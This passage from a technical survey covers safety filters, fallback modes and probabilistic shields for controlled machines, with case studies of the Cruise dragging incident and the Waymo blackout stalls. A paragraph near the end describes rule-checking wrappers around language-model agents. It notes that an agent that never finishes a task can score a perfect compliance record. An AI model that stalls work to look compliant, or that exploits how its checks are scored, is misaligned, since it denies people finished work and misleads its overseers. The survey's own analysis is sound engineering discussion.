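Now let g = h + D/γ, which is the margin measured from a boundary D/γ further out. It changes at the same rate as h, and −γh − D equals −γg, so the inequality becomes ġ ≥ −γg. This is the strict barrier condition again, with g in place of h. As before, g can fall no faster than an exponential curve, so g(t) ≥ e^(−γt)g(0). Writing this in terms of h gives

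h(t) ≥ e^(−γt)h(0) − (D/γ)(1 − e^(−γt)).

A machine that starts in the safe set therefore stays in the larger set h ≥ −D/γ. With γ = 2 per second and D = 0.5 m/s, it can go at most 25 cm past the boundary. The formula also shows that a machine starting 1 m inside needs at least 0.8 seconds to reach the boundary.

This result is the strongest argument for relaxing a constraint. If the designer moves the boundary 25 cm inward and then relaxes the filter, the larger set is the original safe set. The designer gives up 25 cm of space, but the QP always has a solution and the original constraint always holds.

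For the robot whose controller drives it at a wall, the designer can work out D from the controller's speed limit before the robot moves. If the controller never commands more than 1 m/s, the filter with a quadratic penalty and λ = 10 never uses more than 0.1 m/s of slack, so D is 0.1 m/s. With γ = 1 per second, the formula gives a maximum violation of 10 cm, which is exactly where the robot stopped.

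A proof that D bounds the slack must cover the whole of the larger set. Suppose a robot should stay 1 m away from people and can retreat at 1 m/s, while a pedestrian walks towards it at 1.5 m/s. With γ = 2, the filter needs a slack of 0.5 m/s when the gap reaches 1 m. The gap keeps closing, so the slack reaches 1 m/s when the pedestrian is 25 cm inside the limit, and the two collide two seconds after the pedestrian crosses the limit. A test that ended when the gap reached 1 m would miss this and suggest D = 0.5 m/s, with a worst violation of 25 cm. No value of D works here, because the filter needs a slack of D + 0.5 m/s at the edge of the set that D defines. In general, proving the bound means proving that g is a valid CBF, so the designer has to do the usual analysis for the larger set.

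The largest slack seen in tests cannot replace this proof. In *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems*, Gracia, Krupa and colleagues (2025) connected an industrial controller with soft constraints to a simulated chemical reactor and scored each run by how badly it broke the constraints. After 1,156 random runs, they could state that a new run would score no worse than the fifth-worst with a probability of at least 97%. The chance that an unrepresentative sample makes this statement false is at most one in a million. However, the statement applies only to runs drawn from the same conditions, and the violation could be of any size in up to 3% of them, whereas a proved D covers every run that meets its assumptions.

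The same experiments support tightening the constraints, which moves the boundary inward. Without tightening, the fifth-worst score was 6.68. Tripling the penalty weight lowered it only to 6.60, while tightening the constraints at the original weight lowered it to 0.0045.

### Input-to-state safety

The derivation doesn't depend on what causes δ. A gust that pushes the robot towards the wall at 0.2 m/s affects the margin as much as 0.2 m/s of slack. With D = 0.5 m/s and γ = 2, slack and gusts of up to 0.2 m/s together allow a violation of up to 35 cm.

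Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) proved a general result of this kind in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*. They assume that the barrier condition also holds in a region around the safe set. Outside the set, h is negative, so the condition forces it to rise and the machine moves back toward the set. If a small enough disturbance persists, the machine instead approaches a larger set, h ≥ −ε, where ε increases with the maximum disturbance. Xu and colleagues describe this as input-to-state stability. The corresponding safety property is *input-to-state safety*, which means that a bounded disturbance can take the machine only a bounded distance out of the safe set, and this distance shrinks to zero as the disturbance does. The bound D/γ is the simplest example.

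The assumption about the surrounding region is demanding. The car with the margin h = d − v²/(2a) has a valid CBF inside its safe set, but if a wet patch of road makes h negative, full braking can keep h from falling further but cannot raise it. A CBF can therefore be valid throughout the safe set without providing a way to return to it from outside.

### Predictive control barrier functions

Softening a planner's constraints doesn't provide a way back either. The planner always finds a plan, but nothing ensures that following its plans returns the machine to the safe set. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, designed a planner for which they could prove this. It plans a fixed number of steps ahead, aims to end each plan in a terminal set, and never relaxes the actuator limits. At every time step it does the following:

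1. It finds the smallest total slack that any plan needs, without considering the action that the learned controller proposes. The total, S, adds up the slack at each planned step and includes a heavily weighted term for missing the terminal set.
2. It keeps those slack values as upper limits and, among the plans that respect them, picks the one whose first action is closest to the proposed action.
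3. It carries out that first action, measures the new state and starts again.

The planner sets the slack before it chooses a command, so unlike a filter with a quadratic penalty, it never uses extra slack to stay closer to the learned controller's command.

To show that the machine recovers, Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that S keeps falling until it reaches zero. They start from the shift-and-append proof of recursive feasibility, which is not enough on its own. Suppose a car must stay within 2 m of the centre line. It is now 1.90 m out, and its best plan passes through 2.00, 2.05, 2.00 and 1.90 m. The plan breaks the limit once, by 5 cm, so the total slack stays at 5 cm until the car has passed that point. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limit slightly at each successive step of the plan. The table shows the effect of tightening it by 1 cm per step.

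| Time step | Car's distance from centre line | Total slack, same limit throughout | Total slack S, tightened limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 m | 5 cm | 11 cm |
| 1 | 2.00 m | 5 cm | 8 cm |
| 2 | 2.05 m | 5 cm | 6 cm |
| 3 | 2.00 m | 0 | 0 |

As each planned position comes one step closer, its limit loosens and it needs less slack. Replanning at each step can only lower the total slack further.

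Some plans cannot reach the terminal set in the available steps. For these, the planner needs a control barrier function (CBF) for the terminal set that also works in a region around it, so that some action always brings the end of the plan closer to the set. If the weight on the terminal term is large enough, this gain outweighs any new violation just before the end.

The resulting theorem guarantees that once the machine is in the set of states with S = 0, it stays there. If it starts outside that set but within a recovery region, it approaches the set over time. The theorem doesn't limit how long the return takes, and it assumes an exact model and no further disturbances.

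The proof implies a fixed limit on the size of the violation, although the theorem doesn't give one. The current violation is one of the terms in S, and S never rises, so no later violation can exceed the starting value of S. In the table this limit is 11 cm, and the car's worst violation is 5 cm. The limit can be very loose if the plan misses the terminal set, because Wabersich and Zeilinger weight the penalty for missing it by 1,000 in one example and 100,000 in another. The table also shows that S can fall while the car moves further out.

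In their vehicle simulation, a car travelling at about 5 m/s had to stay within 2 m of the centre line and planned 2.5 seconds ahead. It returned from each of the extreme starting points they tried.

Solving two planning problems at every step takes a lot of computation. Didier and Zeilinger (2024), in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, train a neural network to estimate S, so that the filter only has to look one step ahead. They prove, in the input-to-state form, that the machine converges to a neighbourhood of the safe set and stays there, provided the network's errors and the disturbances are too small to push it out of the recovery region. Their filter has a solution in every state, including states outside the recovery region, where the theorem doesn't apply.

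*A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2022) allows disturbances of any size. Its planner starts each plan from a nearby state from which the machine could meet every constraint, and adds a penalty for the gap between that state and the real one. The paper bounds the sum of the squared violations over any period by three terms. One grows with the machine's initial distance from the states that have an acceptable plan, one shrinks as the penalty weight λ increases, and one is proportional to the sum of the squared disturbances. When actuators have limits, the result holds only for a machine that settles down by itself, such as a set of draining water tanks.

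Köhler and Zeilinger call this bound "largely qualitative" because its constants are hard to calculate. Even with known constants, it would limit only the sum of squared violations, so a limit of 1 m² would allow either a hundred violations of 10 cm or a single violation of 1 m.

### Guarantees for a widened set

The limit D/γ is fixed before the machine starts. In other designs, the controller calculates during operation how far to widen the constraint. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026) proves a guarantee for one such controller, which predicts from recorded data without an explicit model of the machine.

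The controller stores its past prediction errors. When it makes a new plan, it draws many random sequences of these errors, called scenarios, and adds each one to the predicted outputs. The plan must satisfy the limits in every scenario. A general theorem about such problems then bounds the probability that a newly drawn sequence of errors would break the limits. For a violation probability of at most ε, with a chance of at most β that this bound is wrong, the controller needs

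(2/ε)(ln(1/β) + n)

scenarios, where n is the number of free variables in the plan.

If no plan satisfies every scenario, slack widens the limits, with a linear penalty on the slack weighted heavily enough to be exact. Zieglmeier and colleagues show that the probability bound still holds, but for the widened limits, which are the smallest enlargement that makes the problem feasible.

"Relocates" is a fair description, but "never invalidates" is misleading. Consider a tank with a permitted level of 2 m and a rim at 2.2 m. If the controller needs half a metre of slack, the certificate gives a 90% probability that the level stays below 2.5 m, and this remains true even if the tank overflows. The operator wanted a certificate for the 2 m limit and no longer has one. The slack also has no maximum, so some widened limit will always satisfy the theorem. Because the controller chooses the slack anew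 at each step, no single widened limit covers a whole run.

Zieglmeier and colleagues also prove that their relaxed controller is recursively feasible, but only in the sense that the relaxed problem always has a solution because the slack has no limit. They acknowledge that this differs from the classical results, in which the original constraints remain feasible.

Even with zero slack, the theorem covers only errors drawn from the stored record, so it applies to future operation only as far as that record is representative. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁶, the theorem's formula requires 19,497 scenarios in a Boeing 747 example and 3,797 in a two-tank example. The controller used only 50 and 20 in the simulations, because Zieglmeier and colleagues consider the formula too conservative in practice.

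In simulation, the method still reduced violations from 82 under the standard controller to none with the aircraft operating at its limits, and from 397 to 40 in the tank example. These figures are evidence that the method works in those simulations, but the certificate does not cover them.

### Ranked constraints

A machine with several constraints can often keep the important ones by breaking a minor one. Suppose a car is 30 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s, too close to stop, but it can steer into an empty lane across a solid line. With a weighted sum of penalties, the choice between hitting the obstacle and crossing the line depends on the weights. *Lexicographic control* ranks the constraints instead, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before considering the second.

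The controller first finds the smallest possible violation of the highest-ranked constraint. It then minimises the violation of the second constraint, using only actions that keep the first violation at its minimum, and continues down the list. It addresses performance last. The two-stage planner of Wabersich and Zeilinger is a simple case that ranks safety above closeness to the learned controller's command.

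| Rank | When the controller breaks the constraint | When the original safety theorem still holds |
|---|---|---|
| First | only if no available action satisfies it | if its margin is a valid CBF by itself |
| Second | only if no action that is best for the first satisfies it | if some action always satisfies the first and second together |
| Lower | only if no action that is best for all higher ranks satisfies it | if some action always satisfies it and all higher ranks together |

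The highest-priority constraint can keep its hard guarantee no matter how many lower-priority ones the controller gives up. Violations of those lower-priority constraints have no guaranteed size limit unless the designer proves one separately.

Under strict ranking, if the car cannot avoid the obstacle, the controller will leave its lane by 3 m to reduce the impact speed by 0.1 m/s, because no gain on a lower constraint can compensate for a loss on a higher one. If only one action minimises the top violation, the lower constraints have no influence. A designer can avoid this by allowing a small tolerance at each rank, but the guarantee for the higher constraints then weakens by that tolerance.

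Ranking the constraints one step at a time can also be short-sighted. A car that stays in its lane while it could still swerve may reach a point where it can no longer avoid the obstacle. *Minimum-violation planning* compares whole routes. For each route, the planner adds up how long or how badly the car would break each rule. It picks the route with the lowest totals, comparing the most important rule first. The guarantee covers the entire route, as long as the map and the predictions about other road users are correct.

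*Rulebooks* for automated driving allow the ranking to be incomplete. A rulebook might place pedestrian safety above both lane keeping and the speed limit without ranking those two against each other. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less. The planner can guarantee that no available plan is strictly better than the one it chose. But if one plan crosses a line and another exceeds the speed limit, both may satisfy that guarantee, and the rulebook provides no basis for choosing between them.

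### Violations that cannot be undone

Returning to the safe set has no value if the first violation destroys the machine or kills someone. The recovery theorems therefore give no useful guarantee wherever h = 0 marks the point of contact. In the equations, the robot that stops 10 cm beyond the wall can drive back out, but a real robot would have hit the wall, and the equations would no longer describe it. Köhler and Zeilinger accept that this objection applies to their own method, and they recommend robust designs, which assume a known limit on the disturbances, for applications that cannot tolerate any violation.

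The objection is weaker when the constraint boundary lies some distance from the harm. A car that drifts 5 cm over its limit on an empty road has usually harmed nobody and mainly needs to return quickly. If the boundary is 25 cm from a wall, a proved bound of D/γ = 25 cm on the overshoot prevents a crash even though the machine breaks its constraint. The designer then has to state both distances, because the theorem guarantees only that the machine won't crash into the wall, even if it crosses the boundary.

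Recovery can also begin while the machine is still within its constraints. Wabersich and Zeilinger's planner may need slack only because it cannot reach the terminal set in the available number of steps. A strict planner would have no solution in this situation, but theirs may return the machine to the states with S = 0 without violating any constraint.

When a collision is unavoidable and the controller can only make it less severe, the amount of slack is a poor measure of harm. A planner that minimises the predicted distance past a wall doesn't necessarily minimise the speed at impact, so a designer who wants to reduce injuries should penalise that speed directly.

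Where no violation is acceptable, the alternative is to keep the strict problem feasible at all times. Safari and Hoagg (2026), in *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control*, require every plan to stay within the constraints and to end in a backup set that the machine can remain in. They also let the optimisation adjust how far ahead the plan reaches, so that it always has a solution without slack. In 100 simulated trials with a ground robot among dense obstacles, their controller had no safety violations and reached the goal more often than the three methods they compared it with. The proof requires a known backup set and a robot that moves as the model predicts, so an unexpected push can still put the robot in a state with no acceptable plan.

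## Fallback modes

A fallback mode switches the machine to a backup controller, usually a much simpler one, instead of using slack to loosen the constraint. If the backup takes over early enough, the machine still satisfies its original constraint. The safety proof then depends on the backup controller and the timing of the switch, and it holds however badly the learned controller behaves.

### The Simplex architecture

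The standard design of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*, which belongs to a wider practice called *run-time assurance*. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three components. A high-performance controller, often a learned one, runs the machine in normal conditions. A high-assurance controller, simple enough to verify, is the backup. A decision module monitors the state and the proposed actions, and switches between the two controllers. This module replaces an action completely, unlike a safety filter, which changes it as little as possible. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the aim is to limit the learned controller's authority rather than to verify the controller.

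*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) sets out when a machine must switch to its backup controller. A state is *recoverable* if the backup, starting there, keeps the machine within its constraints forever. The recoverable states form an invariant set under the backup, so a machine that starts in the set stays in it. Because the decision module acts at intervals, it has to switch slightly before the machine reaches the edge of this set. A common rule calculates the distance to leave from the edge by multiplying the fastest rate at which the state can change by the length of a time step.

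For the car driving at a wall, the backup is full braking at 5 m/s², so at 20 m/s a state is recoverable if the wall is at least 40 m away. If the module checks the state every 0.1 s and the learned controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², the car could be 2 m closer and moving at 20.3 m/s by the next check. It would then need 41.2 m to stop, so the module must switch to braking when the wall is about 43.2 m away. If half a second passes between measuring the state and applying the brakes, it must switch at nearly 57 m.

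The module can return control once the machine is safe and stable again. Designers usually require a larger margin for returning control than for taking it, because with the same threshold for both, the car would alternate between accelerating and braking hard.

The combination is safe if three premises hold:

1. The backup keeps the machine safe from every state that the designer has classed as recoverable.
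2. The switch happens while the machine is still in one of those states.
3. The backup works when the module calls on it.

The calculation for the car addresses the first two but not the third, because it assumes working brakes and a correct speed reading.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes two ways to establish that the backup is safe. Engineers can verify the backup, the monitor and the switching logic in advance, or they can make no assumption about the backup and check its output while the machine runs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that the second approach can work. The learned controller may act only if the machine would still have a backup plan that passes a safety check. If the check fails, the machine carries out the last plan that passed. That plan must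 end in a state the machine can remain in, such as at rest.

The backup can be a neural network that sometimes outputs unsafe commands, as long as a check rejects those commands. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft despite such errors. A poor backup reduces performance because its plans fail the check more often, which causes more handovers. The check still requires an accurate model of the machine and its surroundings.

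### The Cruise collision

A self-driving car's fallback aims for what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state for a car that cannot or should not continue its trip. Stopping in the lane is the quickest way to reach it, but leaves the car in traffic. Pulling over is usually better, but the car has to keep moving to do it.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, operated driverless taxis in San Francisco. After a collision, its software made the car pull over in many cases and stay where it was in others. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the software chose between these responses by classifying the crash according to the other road users involved, the point of impact and the apparent severity.

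On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and steered right but still struck her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) underneath it. She survived with injuries.

The engineering consultancy Exponent identified three errors in a technical analysis for General Motors, which had commissioned it (Carrier Management, 2024). The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's own position. As a result, the car kept moving when it should have made an emergency stop.

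The failed assumption here was that the backup was safe. Pulling over is safe after many collisions, but not when a person is under the car. Pulling over and staying still have different sets of recoverable states, so the software had to identify which situation it was in, using perception that had just failed. A backup gives little protection if it shares its main weakness with the system it replaces. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes this point about redundancy in general, noting that duplicate computers share design faults, while different algorithms or kinds of sensor are less likely to fail together.

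By definition, the recoverable set contains no state in which the machine has already broken its constraint, so a proof about the set does not cover what the car should do after hitting someone. The designer needs a separate analysis for those states, with its own constraint, such as not moving while a person may be under the car.

Cruise called the circumstances rare and gave this as one reason its review took about three weeks. Cruise (2024) and General Motors commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise filed with the state. The firm noted that no Cruise car had previously injured a pedestrian in over five million miles of driving. Those miles therefore gave no evidence of how the fallback would treat an injured pedestrian. Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless units and said that with the update the car would have stayed still. NHTSA, the federal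 road safety regulator, quotes Cruise's description of the defect in the published summary of its own investigation, so the summary is not independent evidence about the cause.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. It accused the company of failing to disclose the pullover, which it said "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". Quinn Emanuel found that employees had played or tried to play the full video for regulators but had not pointed out the dragging. Several of the meetings had connection problems. The firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Its lawyers interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors but no regulators, and they did not assess whether the cars were safe.

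The same investigation found that press staff, who did not yet know about the pullover, had drafted a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact. The statement was true of the first stop but omitted the fallback's later pullover.

### Default actions and learned fallbacks

Timing the switch is a particular problem for shields. In one version of the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues designed, the learning agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield takes the first safe one. If every action on the list is unsafe, the shield chooses a safe action that is not listed. Such an action always exists while the system is inside the winning region.

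A shield without a winning region may block every action. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) build a shield by recording each catastrophic action and the state in which the agent took it. The shield then blocks that action in that state. If it blocks every action in some state, the agent follows "some default policy", which their definition does not specify.

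When the shield has blocked every available action, the default policy still has to choose one of them. If the record of known catastrophes is correct, any choice repeats one, which the method is meant to prevent. If the shield is overcautious, as a learned approximation of the record can be, the default action may be harmless. Some shields choose the least risky of the blocked actions, which requires estimating the risk of each.

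Shperberg and colleagues show with an example how the switch can come too late. An agent enters a chain of states in which both available actions lead to the next state, and the last state is unsafe. Blocking both actions just before the end does not help, because the harm became unavoidable when the agent entered the chain. They therefore assume that the agent receives a label identifying the action that made the harm unavoidable, perhaps from a simulator run backwards or from accident investigators. If the labels are correct, the shield learns from the first accident to block entry to the chain, so the agent does not need a default action inside it.

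In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) define the backup as a safety controller that permits an action only if it will also have an action to permit in every state that could follow. The shield accepts the agent's action if it leads only to such states, and otherwise substitutes one of the controller's. If the system starts in a state the controller covers, a backup action is therefore available at every later step and the system stays safe. Jin and colleagues assume they are given this controller and treat its design as outside their scope. Their theorem is correct, but an engineer who applies it still has to build the controller and prove that it will always have an action to permit.

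In other designs, the fallback is a learned policy. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained a four-legged robot to play a touchdown game, in which it loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. A critic network evaluates whether an action is safe against a worst-case opponent. The filter runs a fixed number of optimisation steps to find an action close to the proposed one that the critic rates as safe. If it finds none, it uses a fallback policy trained alongside the critic against a simulated adversary.

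This fallback can start too late if the critic accepted unsafe actions in earlier steps. It can also start when a safe action exists, because the search may run out of steps before finding it. Since the critic and the fallback policy come from the same training, they may both be unreliable in the same unfamiliar states.

Wu and colleagues prove a theorem about perfect filters and acknowledge that guarantees for imperfect ones remain an open question. In simulation, 90.0% of episodes were free of safety violations in the symmetric game, where both players had the same task, and 87.9% were when one attacked and the other defended. Against a human opponent, the physical robot avoided violations in eight of ten trials as attacker and nine of ten as defender. Adding the filter to a robot trained by another method raised the share of safe episodes in the symmetric game from 69.1% to 91.5%. But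 these are measured rates, and the fallback has no proven set of states from which it succeeds.

The alternative is to prove before deployment that the shield will always have an action it can allow. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) does this for a robot that navigates without a map, using a laser scanner. A shield is *realizable* if, for every possible sensor reading and every possible content of the shield's memory, at least one action satisfies all the rules. If the shield is not realizable, the designer changes the rules before deploying the robot.

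The memory matters because the shield also stops the robot from going round in circles, by forbidding it to repeat roughly the same action in roughly the same position within a set number of steps. This rule improves performance but leaves fewer permitted actions. With a memory of 100 steps and a coarse definition of "the same action", the shield ran out of permitted actions at some point in 336 of 500 test episodes. With the same memory and a much finer definition, it never ran out in 500 episodes. The realizability check nevertheless proved that this version could also run out, in situations the tests had not reached.

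The check covers only the rules and the model of the robot's motion, which Kim and colleagues assume is deterministic. In one test, they deliberately gave the robot's controller no laser data. Without a shield, the robot collided in 78% of runs. A shield with only the collision rules reduced this to zero, but when they added the loop rule, about 1% of runs ended in a collision. They attribute these collisions to obstacles that the scanner's few beams missed. Calculating a safe action quickly enough for real-time use remains an open problem for their method.

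### The Waymo power outage

Some fallbacks depend on a person. A Waymo robotaxi treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for an answer before crossing. On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and added to congestion.

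Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, although Waymo noted that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, which fits the explanation that most cars were waiting for an answer rather than broken.

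A calculation with invented figures shows how such a backlog develops. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per answer. The workers receive 400 requests an hour and can answer 1,200, so the cars hardly wait. In a blackout, each moving car might ask three times an hour. Stopped cars then accumulate at intersections until only 400 are still moving, which generate the 1,200 requests an hour that the workers can handle. The other 400 are stopped at any moment, waiting 20 minutes on average for an answer.

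A backup that is available to any single car may therefore be unavailable to the whole fleet. Staffing for the usual number of requests works if cars need help independently, but in a blackout they all need it at once. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the road could require moving them in a particular order. That is difficult if remote workers handle each car separately.

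The city's records show more serious effects than Waymo's first accounts. In January, a company representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In February, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) listed 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires. Firefighters encountered the first of these cars at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests that Waymo described, so the backlog may not explain every case.

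Emergency dispatchers had a telephone line to Waymo for such situations, but it was overloaded too. They made 31 calls lasting over two and a half hours in total, and SFMTA estimated that they spent a large majority of that time on hold. Dispatchers had also failed to get an effective response on this line in June 2025.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. This is fair in that the cars stopped and asked for help as Waymo had designed them to, but the design relied on a prompt answer without ensuring that one would be available. A guarantee against collisions would not have covered the main harm either, because a stationary car can block an ambulance without hitting anything.

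Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which indirectly monitors whether the backup is still available. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that its cars request confirmation less often. This reduces the load on remote workers but makes safe crossing depend more on the driving software.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether these changes are enough. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo apologised for the disruption at a city hearing in March 2026 but declined to disclose its ratio of remote workers to cars. SFCTA also counted at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car manually. Waymo's filing shows roughly 1,500 stops, which SFCTA's summary wrongly describes as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

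State regulators' later decisions have not settled the matter. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an expansion of Waymo's service in August, after staff asked for more information about rider safety during disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had cited the blackout in objecting that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, but staff ruled this out of scope because the DMV is responsible for safety on the road. The DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways in November, but KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links that order to construction zones. Waymo cars had also contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July, and San Francisco's mayor asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco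 seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### Machines without a safe stop

A robotaxi that stops may block the road, but it stays upright. A humanoid robot has to balance actively, so cutting its power makes it fall, possibly onto someone. It cannot always stop by freezing in place either. In a standard simplified model of walking, a robot moving at speed v with its centre of mass at height z can come to rest only if it places its foot a distance v√(z/g) ahead of its centre of mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With the centre of mass at 0.9 m, that distance is 15 cm at 0.5 m/s and 45 cm at 1.5 m/s.

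A walking robot may need to take another step to stop safely. That step requires power, working sensors, a working controller and a clear patch of floor. The robot's recoverable states are those from which it can still reach the foothold it needs. An emergency stop that cuts the power prevents the robot from taking that step when it needs to.

The usual ways of stopping an industrial machine are harder to apply to a standing humanoid robot. The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, which makes a standing humanoid fall over. Category 1 brings the machine to rest and then cuts the power, so it is suitable only if the robot first sits, kneels or lies down. Category 2 leaves the power on after the machine has stopped, so it relies on the balance controller continuing to work. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting a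 separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay stable.

Software agents built on language models can also run out of permitted actions. A developer can put an agent inside a wrapper, which checks each proposed action, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, against a set of rules. If the rules permit none of the agent's proposals, the wrapper can end the task, ask a person or tell the agent to try again. Ending the task is safe only if the unfinished work does no harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database, for example, may leave it unusable. Asking a person works only while someone has time to answer, and repeated attempts need a limit. A run that the wrapper ends early usually counts as obeying the rules, so an agent that never finishes anything can have a perfect compliance record. A blocked proposal followed by a permitted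 one may count as a violation, a success or both, depending on whether the developer scores proposals or executed actions.

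## Shields that allow a set probability of harm

The classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues blocks every action that could lead to harm, however unlikely the harm is. When outcomes are partly random, this can leave an agent with almost no permitted actions. For example, a strict enough shield would never let a self-parking car leave its space, because a pedestrian might step in front of it. In a small test world with a slippery floor and a pit, an agent without a shield fell into the pit in 12.5% of runs, but a classical shield allowed only 2% of the actions the agent proposed.

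Probabilistic shields accept a small chance of harm. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) tested such shields on simulated cars in a parking lot. The shields rely on a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model that gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. Software can use this model to calculate each action's *minimum risk*, the probability of eventual harm if the machine takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks actions whose minimum risk exceeds a threshold the designer sets.

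### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold sets the same requirement in every state, while a relative threshold compares each action with the best one available. If the threshold is 0.6 and the best action avoids harm with probability 0.75, an absolute shield allows any action that avoids harm with probability at least 0.6, and a relative shield requires at least 0.45 (0.6 × 0.75). If the best action avoided harm with probability only 0.5, the absolute shield would block every action, while the relative shield would require at least 0.30.

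*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a relative shield that applies the factor to the probability of harm instead. With a threshold of 0.6, it allows an action if 0.6 times the action's minimum risk is no greater than the safest action's minimum risk. The table shows the lowest probability of avoiding harm that each rule accepts at this threshold.

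| Best action avoids harm with probability | Absolute | Relative, applied to avoiding harm | Relative, applied to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | blocks everything | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 0.30 | blocks everything | 0.18 | blocks nothing |

The rule in the last column becomes more lenient as the machine's situation becomes more dangerous. If a risk-free action exists, the rule allows only risk-free actions, as a classical shield does. If even the safest action carries a risk of 0.6 or more, the rule allows every action. Jansen and colleagues point out that a designer can change the factor during operation to permit only the safest actions in critical states.

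They argue for a relative threshold on the grounds that in some states every action is dangerous but one is less dangerous than the others, and a shield should still be able to favour it. They prove that their shield never blocks every action. It also never removes the safest action, so the machine can always behave as safely as the situation permits, but it doesn't have to. The shield sets no absolute minimum for safety. If the best action has a 10% chance of avoiding harm, the rule in the third column also allows one with a 6% chance.

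### When an absolute threshold blocks everything

Some recent shields use an absolute threshold where possible and a relative one elsewhere. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield for an agent that learns only from recorded data. They know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but they have to estimate the transition probabilities. They calculate an interval for each one, wide enough that there is at least a 90% chance that all the intervals contain the true values. The shield then assumes the worst values within the intervals.

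These intervals can be wide. If there are a thousand transitions to estimate, a hundred observations of an action are enough to estimate each of its transition probabilities only to within about 22 percentage points. Ten thousand observations reduce this to about 2 points. When data is scarce, an absolute threshold may therefore block every action, even if a safe one exists.

Galesloot and colleagues assume that every state has at least one action that meets the threshold, and they say that otherwise "no shield exists". Their safety theorem relies on this assumption to guarantee that, with a probability of at least 90%, the true minimum risk of every permitted action is within the limit. But they note in a remark that when no action qualifies, the program selects the action closest to the threshold and also allows any others within a small margin of it.

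This closest-to-safest rule sets a relative threshold. Galesloot and colleagues use a 20% limit in three of their four test environments. With that limit and a margin of 5 percentage points, the shield would permit actions with a risk of up to 40% in a state whose safest action has a 35% risk. The theorem does not cover such states. The shield still ensures that the estimated risk of the chosen action is close to the lowest available, a stronger guarantee than the unspecified default actions of some other shields provide. Galesloot and colleagues do not report how often their experiments needed the rule.

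They also infer safety from average reward instead of reporting how often harm occurred. In their tests, unsafe states have a negative reward and all other states have a reward of zero or more, so a negative average means that an agent sometimes reaches an unsafe state. With the shield, the average stayed above zero in three of the four environments. In the fourth, a set of randomly generated models with many traps, it started slightly below zero when data was scarce.

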